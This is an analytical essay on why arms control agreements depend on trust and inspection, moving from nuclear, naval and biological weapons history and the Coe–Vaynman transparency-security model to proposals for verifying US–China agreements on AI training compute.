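Other governments complain instead that Washington abandons agreements openly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no expiry date, but it let either party withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. He argued that the treaty prevented Americans from defending themselves against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal was legal, and Bush did not accuse Russia of cheating, but Russia could do nothing about losing a limit it considered essential to the nuclear balance.

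The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 is a more damaging example. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment, and inspections to check them, in return for relief from economic sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to those limits. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States anyway and reimposed sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Trump's objections were to the terms of the deal, so Iran could not have met them by complying more carefully. A government considering an agreement with the United States has to allow for the possibility that a later president will object to its terms and withdraw.

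US technology controls are another reason China distrusts Washington. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, describing the measures as a way to limit China's military. But a few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had called for "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Beijing therefore had some reason to see the controls as an attempt to hold back the whole country, and Xi later accused Western countries of containing and suppressing China.

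Chinese scholars approach talks about AI safety with similar suspicion. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises views on working with the United States on AI that several of them published around the time of Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models. But she said that China would not accept technology review frameworks defined by the United States alone, and warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. She also observed that the harder each side pursues safety through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, which is the security dilemma again. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and blamed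 talk of an "AI race" for increasing mistrust.

These scholars do not speak for their government, and people who publish in China have reasons to avoid criticising it. Even so, the difference between their complaint and the American one matters for negotiators. Washington fears that Beijing would cheat on an agreement in secret, and inspectors could do a lot about that. Beijing fears that Washington would use the agreement to keep China behind, or simply leave it, and inspectors could do very little about either.

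### Whether distrust is the decisive obstacle

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power would make any state prefer mutual restraint. If they are right, distrust is the main obstacle to that restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on the assumptions. In its model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper then varies the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, the cost of a catastrophe and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

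Four situations are possible in the model, and distrust is the obstacle to a pause in only one. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If it would be less bad, they may be in the assurance game, where distrust can prevent a pause that both would prefer. Sometimes the leader prefers to pause, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. If both fear the other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race, even if they expect the race to end badly. This last situation is most likely when the two are almost level. The American lead over China of four to nine months may be small enough for that, although the model does not include a way to convert months into its measure of advantage.

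Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but they argue that the world is moving towards the situations in which a pause is possible, because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to how Xi or Trump would weigh the risk. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

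Leaders may also be too comfortable with the alternative to an agreement. Weisiger observes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to make Cold War governments take the danger of nuclear war seriously enough to negotiate, and that nothing comparable has happened between today's great powers. In the assurance game, complacent leaders place a higher value on a mutual race. If they value it at 3 instead of 2, the trust threshold rises from 67% to 75%. A frightening accident might therefore improve the chances of an agreement as much as a decade of good behaviour, though Weisiger doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War had much effect.

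Coe and Vaynman (2019) raise a more fundamental objection in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states fail to agree, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. With enough monitoring, the other side would discover any cheating at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other. The assurance game supports this argument. If a state could detect cheating so quickly that it lost nothing by having held back, being exploited would be worth 2, the same as a mutual race, and the trust threshold would fall to zero. Even an untrustworthy rival would comply, because it would have no time to profit from cheating.

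The history of violations fits this argument fairly well. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the 2015 agreement on hacking had inspectors. The INF Treaty did, but its inspections ended in 2001, and according to the United States, Russia began testing the 9M729 later that decade. Inspections in Iran were extensive, and the inspectors found that Iran was keeping to the limits. That agreement collapsed because the United States wanted different terms, a conflict of interest that inspectors could not resolve.

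It is harder to explain why states refuse the monitoring that would make trust unnecessary. A state with something to hide has an obvious motive, but Coe and Vaynman argue that an honest state may refuse too, because inspectors who can confirm its compliance may also learn how to attack it. Such a state's distrust is about how its rival would use the inspectors' findings.

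## Why inspection is hard to accept

An honest state may expose its weaknesses by proving that it complies with an arms control deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main reason arms control is so rare. They model how much monitoring a deal needs and when that much monitoring would make the deal unsafe.

### A deal without inspectors

In the model, two states, A and B, have a long-running dispute, for example over territory. B can secretly try to build a new weapon. If B succeeds, it would do better in a war, so A would have to offer it more to keep the peace. A tries to find out what B is doing, and can respond with an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up, all of which are expensive.

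In a deal, B gives up the weapon and A gives B a better settlement of the dispute than B could otherwise get. Both can gain because they avoid the cost of arming and fighting. If A detects B cheating, or B turns out to have the weapon, the deal ends and the two sides do what they would have done without a deal.

Suppose first that B admits no inspectors. A then has to rely on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is possible only if

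δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(WnB − VpB)

The last column of the table gives invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance that A, without B's help, detects a period of secret work that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
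| S | What the two sides together gain from the deal, compared with its breakdown | 2 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of secret work | 0.1 |
| WnB | What B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon | 14 |
| VpB | What B could expect if A caught it and the deal ended | 4 |

Everything in dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20, over time. If the deal broke down, A could expect 14 and B 4, which leaves a surplus S of 2.

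The right-hand side of the condition is B's temptation to cheat, which here is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.85. The left-hand side is the most that A can offer B for complying, weighted by the chance that cheating would end the deal, which is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τc) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τc. A therefore needs τc, its chance of detecting secret work in each period, to be at least 39%. Because B would need ten periods on average to build the weapon, at that detection rate it would succeed before A caught it only about 22% of the time if it kept trying.

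| Change to the example, with everything else fixed | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| The weapon is worth half as much to B (WnB − VpB = 5) | 11% |
| The deal saves twice as much (S = 4) | 14% |
| Secret work is twice as likely to succeed (λ = 0.2) | 93% |

It is harder to reassure others about a country with an advanced nuclear industry than about one with none, because the first could build a bomb before anyone noticed. A ban is also harder to monitor than a high limit on weapons, because one hidden bomb matters much more when the limit is zero than when it is a hundred.

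### How inspections can make a deal unsafe

If A's own intelligence has only a 20% chance of detecting that B is arming, B can raise that chance by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however great B's temptation to cheat. But they may also learn where B keeps its missiles or how badly it maintains its tanks. This information could improve A's prospects in a conflict, and A might then prefer attacking B to keeping the deal.

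The condition for detecting cheating still applies, with the inspectors' detection chance, τo, in place of τc, and with values for a breakdown that reflect what A has learned. A deal with inspectors must also meet a second condition:

1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

WoA is what A could expect from a conflict after B had opened its sites. VcB, which is 4 in the example, is what B could expect without a deal after closing them again. The condition requires the deal to be worth at least as much to A as exploiting what it has learned, and at least as much to B as expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

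In the example, WoA can be at most 15.1, compared with 14 before inspections. Suppose the inspectors' discoveries would raise it to 16. B would then have to leave A at least 16 of the 20 to prevent an attack. That would give B at most 4, while expelling the inspectors and arming would be worth about 4.9. Since both sides can foresee this, B never lets the inspectors in.

Whether any level of inspection would work depends on how much else the inspections reveal. In the next table, each percentage point of detection above the initial 20% is assumed to help A in a conflict and hurt B by the same amount.

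| Advantage to A from each extra point of detection | Detection chance needed | Highest detection chance that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 41% | 75% | Yes |
| 0.08 | 53% | 34% | No |

The chance needed is higher than 39% because A has less reason to be generous once it has grown stronger, which makes complying less attractive to B.

Whether a government will accept inspection therefore depends largely on what else is near the thing inspectors need to see. Enriched uranium comes from a few large plants, but a government could turn it into warheads at any of many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 Iran agreement provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Access to those bases might have given the United States a list of targets.

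### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had abandoned nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to communicate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

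Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, he would have accepted them however thorough they were, and there would have been no war. This seems too strong. Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so he had another reason to resist permanent inspections. Removing him had also been official American policy since 1998, and Washington might not have settled for disarmament. But there is good evidence that he feared for his own safety.

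The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. These sources could miss small violations of the weight limits, but governments thought such violations unimportant. Limits on land and air forces were harder to verify this way, because conscripts could return to their units and civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers. Allied inspectors had monitored such limits in defeated Germany, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". He worried most about the effect on France, an ally that might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

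During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile launchers in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) of 1972. Coe and Vaynman give much of the credit to satellites, which made it possible to count silos without visiting them. But they mention in their appendix that the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the freeze, since it had fewer missiles in 1964 and would have had to stay behind.

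The missiles covered by the INF Treaty of 1987 were relatively small and moved on trucks, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but American officials then realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into American factories. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have asked to see the Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether.

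The eventual solution was an inspection that revealed less. A Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could check the second stage as a missile left the factory, without opening its container. The Soviets were still nervous about the scanner, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

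Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. When they discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, Marshal Akhromeev objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that it could accept the embarrassment. The theory is hardest to test here because the record fits two explanations. The trade-off may have become milder, making a treaty possible, or Gorbachev may have wanted a treaty and therefore decided that inspections were harmless. American positions are not always a reliable guide either, because Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

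The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes them important cases, but the figure is not an estimate of how much spending the trade-off caused.

### The test-ban talks, 1958–63

The nuclear test-ban talks are the best-known example of an agreement that failed over the number of inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began them in October 1958, when all three were under pressure to stop spreading radioactive fallout. An atmospheric test scatters debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test may leave nothing detectable abroad except a tremor, which may look like an earthquake.

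Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more, roughly a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look like such explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious ones.

In January 1959 the Americans presented results from their latest underground tests, which suggested that the Geneva system would miss more explosions than the scientists had thought. American physicists then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. It looked to the Soviets as if the Americans were going back on a scientific agreement.

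The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed annual quota of inspections, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the idea in 1959. The following year the United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. By then a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which did nothing to ease Soviet suspicion that inspectors would spy as well as investigate seismic events. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and withdrew its offer of inspections.

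Khrushchev renewed the offer after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In December 1962 he told President Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year, and said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had led him to understand that this would be enough. Dean denied having said so. The United States was then asking for eight to ten, and came down to seven early in 1963. Khrushchev would not go above three. He complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more.

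A gap of four visits could be enough to stop a treaty. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and ten were secret tests. Inspectors who chose three at random would have a 27% chance of picking at least one test, and those who chose seven would have a 53% chance. In the earlier example, where a deal needed a 39% chance of detection, three would be too few and seven enough. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, but they could also visit the site of a test and find no evidence of it. The two sides had also not agreed on what an inspection would involve, because Moscow wanted to settle the number first and Washington wanted to settle the procedures.

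Each inspection was also a security risk for the Soviet side. Its negotiators said that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage, and American analysts concluded in 1963 that Moscow mainly feared they would help the United States find targets. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his forces were. For years, his boasts had implied that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did.

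In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in August, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and had no inspectors. This fits the model, because each side could monitor those tests by itself. The fallout problem largely went away, but the arms race continued. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

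### Which technologies are easier to inspect

Underground nuclear tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. With dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, the problem is telling a weapon from an ordinary product. Almost all technology is dual use to some degree. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties determine how much this matters.

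Two properties of a technology affect how hard inspection is to accept. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how much inspectors need to see. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much damage inspectors could do. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks, but inspectors at a drone factory might learn about many other military drones and about commercial secrets.

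| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements need intrusive inspections: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections: warships, aircraft | A "dead zone" for agreements: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

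Space technology moved from the best position in the table to the worst. When the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States insisted it was harmless but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections could reveal too much.

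Nuclear technology shows why inspectors can be tolerable even where military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants. But they did not mention a risk to the rest of their armed forces, and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed enough over time to count twice, making 29 episodes. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

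No case in the test counts against the theory, which is reason for a little suspicion. The two researchers did the coding themselves, and the theory allows several outcomes. The failure to limit missiles in the 1960s and the success of nuclear inspections both count as strong support, although the two technologies were in the same category at the time. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no agreement limits them, but it is hard to think of a government that has seriously wanted such an agreement.

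Chemical and biological weapons are the most awkward comparison. Both technologies have had the same ratings in the dataset since the 1950s: military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use, military integration is low, and civilian integration is high. Yet chemical technology is in the category where inspections can work, while biological technology is in the dead zone. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. The ratings alone cannot explain this difference.

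The theory is more useful as a guide to where negotiations will get stuck. In explaining SALT I, Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and missiles. By 1971 it was putting missiles in silos and building different rockets for space. If this is right, negotiators can sometimes reduce the need for inspections by persuading states to keep civilian and military versions of a technology visibly separate.

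Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both will be widespread. They suggest agreements on how states behave, which others can observe without inspections, though a violation may do damage before anyone observes it. Their view of AI is a forecast, since their dataset covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It excludes components and means of production, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, so it does not show whether monitoring AI data centres would be easier than monitoring code.

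### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

After the Soviet Union's violations became known, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add the inspections it lacked. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a complete draft in March 2001. The draft would have required governments to declare their main biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have visited some of the declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

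On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not detect cheating, because a country could make a weapon in a small undeclared laboratory or with the equipment of an ordinary vaccine plant. He added that visits could expose American biodefence work and the trade secrets of drug companies, which had lobbied against the visits. The administration also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls on dangerous biological materials and equipment.

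Supporters, including European governments and many arms control specialists, replied that nobody had expected the protocol to catch every violation. They argued that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and harder, because a government would have to keep its lies consistent for years. Hosts could protect secrets by covering equipment or refusing to let visitors take samples, and American chemical companies already admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some were also annoyed that the United States had rejected the draft as too weak after spending years weakening it.

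In the model, the same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive. In the example with the severe trade-off, a deal needs a detection chance of at least 53%, but anything above 34% is unsafe. Inspections with a detection chance between 34% and 53% would therefore be too weak for a deal and still unsafe. The dispute was over whether the trade-off in biology is really that severe.

Iraq offers some evidence for each side. In July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents, after UN inspectors traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. Saddam's son-in-law defected in August, which revealed that Iraq had also put the agents into weapons. Coe and Vaynman say that the extent of the programme came to light only with this defection, but the inspectors' earlier work shows that inspection can uncover a hidden biological programme. These inspectors,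 however, had much greater powers over defeated Iraq than the protocol would have given anyone over the United States.

The fear that inspection would harm American biodefence was also more than an excuse. According to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States had opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 for the same reason. Tests of an anthrax vaccine show which strains it cannot stop, and inspectors could learn this from the laboratory. But secrecy also gave other countries reason for distrust. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government said that the work was defensive, but other countries had no way to check, and Washington would hardly have accepted the same assurance from Moscow.

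In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol, and the convention's review conference broke up without agreement. The members never revived the protocol, but in 2022 they created a new working group whose tasks include compliance and verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it had not produced an agreed verification system by then.

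In 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many do not, and nobody has the job of checking the reports. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He gave no details. A system that analysed only public data would reveal few secrets, but it might miss a small hidden laboratory.

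## Inspecting AI development

Code is hard to inspect, as Vaynman and Volpe warned, and a finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore start with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

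### A rule on declaring training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines one such rule. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of compute, and would prohibit undeclared runs above that amount. Neither would have to slow down. Each would know when the other was about to train a very large model, and would have less reason to start a crash programme because of a rumour. Daley concedes that the rule makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a leader that did would rather not tell its rival about its training runs.

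The rule requires more than the incident channel of 2026, because each side must be able to check the other's declarations. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records of chip use that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat run by both governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for supervised access to the site. Other countries with many AI chips would also have to cooperate, since a developer could train its model abroad.

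*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state has declared and looking for what it has left out. Applying this division to the rule gives the secretariat three questions to answer.

| Question | Possible checks | What the checks could also reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Has the state declared all its large clusters? | Chip registers, visits, satellites, intelligence | Where its computing power is and how fast it could mobilise it |
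| Was each declared run as large as the developer claimed? | Repeating parts of the run, records from the chips | The model, its training data and the developer's methods |
| What were the other chips doing? | Records of other work, measurements of power and network use | Commercial customers, intelligence analysis, military projects |

Baker's group considers a list of computing clusters less sensitive than a record of what the clusters do. A rival could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A record of the clusters' activity may contain the trained model itself, which is worth stealing.

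The secretariat would have to show that no undeclared run had taken place, so it would need to know roughly what all the remaining chips were doing. Much of the intrusion would therefore fall on work the rule does not restrict, including military work. The secretariat would not have to test declared models for dangerous abilities, because the rule sets no limit on what they can do.

### Accounting for the chips

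An example with invented numbers shows how much inspectors would need to know. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A data centre with 50,000 chips can then perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough for one undeclared run above the threshold.

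If inspectors can confirm that 60% of the chips' time went on other work, the remaining 40% was enough for only 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so nobody can have completed a forbidden run there in those 90 days. Over 180 days, the unexplained time is enough for more than 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the inspectors can no longer rule out a run. If the country has ten such data centres and can use them together, inspectors would have to account for about 94% of all chip time to rule out a run in a single quarter.

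Such precision is hard to achieve even when everyone is honest. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips had actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and inspectors would have to work out whether the difference was innocent.

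The records would also have to reach the secretariat while training was still under way. At the speed assumed here, 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a quarterly audit might discover it two months after it ended. Daley observes that a regime which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

### What inspectors could do now

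Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible dozens of methods were and how long each would take to prepare, assuming that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Some of their estimates follow, with preparation times counted from November 2024.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
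| Limiting the connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network use with a known pattern | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure devices that monitor chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The first two methods need no new technology. Companies would report their chips to a register, and inspectors would visit the data centres, check a random sample of chips against the register and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The millions already in use are harder to track because nobody has kept a central record of them. Satellites can spot a data centre under construction, but are unlikely to show whether it will hold AI chips.

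Limiting the connections between groups of chips is a crude way to hinder the training of large models. Inspectors would make sure that the chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for a finished model to answer users in text, but not for many groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would check cables and cameras and would not need to read any code. The limits might slow legitimate work with images and video, and they will become less reliable as developers learn to train models over slower connections.

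Ideally, the chips themselves would produce the evidence. Their built-in security features could sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. Some of these features already protect confidential computing, and UK AISI has used them in a pilot project with Anthropic to run safety tests without exposing sensitive information. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could withstand a determined government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related security technology from Intel and its competitor AMD. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

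Their alternative is to attach separate devices to existing chips, some sampling the data that passes between chips and others measuring power use. Each government would have to make sure that the devices did not also spy or sabotage. Trusted computers could analyse the results and repeat parts of declared training runs to check whether they produced the same model. One way to build trust in these computers is to let the inspecting side supply and operate them while the inspected side guards the room and controls what information leaves. But the computers would still have to receive code and models, and in some of the futures that Scher and Thiergart consider, these would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

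Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors more access can reduce the need for special verification technology. Inspectors who can read the code running on a chip do not need a special device to work out what the chip is doing. A government could therefore have verification soon if it accepted very intrusive inspections, while less intrusive methods would take years.

Intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers are already available. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective because they have worked elsewhere and can reveal almost any kind of violation. But Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues' view seems safer when the violator is a state, which can choose its staff for loyalty and punish their families. Still,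 a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet.

An earlier study estimated that secure hardware was two to five years away. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, knew of no significant progress since then and thought it would take another two to five years.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

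Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence because it thinks the technology could kill everyone. Their draft goes far beyond a declaration rule. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It also describes in unusual detail what strict verification might require.

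A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit all its training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. An official from either country could therefore prevent a company in the other from training even a medium-sized model. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and hand over a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a smaller cluster could not easily complete a banned run. The declared facilities would have continuous on-site monitoring. The rules would also cover military and intelligence data centres,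 although these could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners.

Besides its rules on machines, the draft would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers in each other's countries and place auditors inside selected organisations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Each country would also have to accept up to 20 inspections a year of suspicious sites and give access within 24 hours.

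Washington would thus have to let Chinese officials examine its companies' most valuable code, question its researchers and learn where almost all its AI chips are. Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement the United States would give up its lead and sensitive information could leak, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

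Even so, the draft has a large gap, because the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members are those two countries. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would leave the other side as uncertain as before.

The draft agreement tells inspectors to protect secrets, but it also requires the agreement's technical body to give Washington and Beijing everything it receives or produces, without filtering. Each government could then reach its own conclusions about compliance, but the Chinese government would also receive whatever the technical body learned about an American laboratory.

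### Better analysis and the fear of spying

Daley accepts the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. He adds that the problem is self-reinforcing in AI, because the tools that find a prohibited training run can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless.

Suppose American data centres send the secretariat monthly totals of chip use. Chinese analysts could combine these with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate how often a laboratory runs experiments and when its next model will be ready. Gaps in the totals might show how reliable American computing is. China could also keep the figures until it had better AI to analyse them, so Washington would have to consider what they might reveal years later.

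Washington might respond by sending less detailed figures, and Beijing would do the same. Each would be less sure that the other was complying. American opponents of the agreement could use this uncertainty to demand inspections inside Chinese data centres, and Beijing would probably ask for equal access in return. That would increase the fear of spying and restart the argument. In Daley's view, a technically better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

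He takes the political part of this argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Scientists can estimate how likely inspectors are to miss a violation, but only politicians can decide how much risk is acceptable. In the test-ban debate, opponents assumed that hiding an explosion in a large cavern would be easy, while supporters pointed out how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. The same dispute is likely over a compute threshold. An official who wants to block an agreement can keep describing new ways to cheat and treat each one as proof that verification is impossible.

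Daley's argument is plausible, but he does not measure the effect, and the history of arms control offers evidence for and against it. Better satellites helped to make SALT I possible without inspectors. Foreign analysts can also study American satellite images and job advertisements without any agreement, so by joining one the United States would reveal only what its records add to what those analysts already know. If better tools let inspectors manage with less data from the host, the cycle could reverse. The political part of the cycle is harder to avoid, since a senator can demand more certainty whether or not the technology improves.

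### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's main remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer to whether a state is complying from everything else, instead of relying on inspectors to ignore what they see. Its designers would have to specify what each method could reveal and test how much information leaked when someone asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data. The inspected state could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on.

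This has some technical support. A zero-knowledge protocol mathematically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced information leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He cautions that success in those tasks does not show that a whole regime could keep its secrets from a hostile state.

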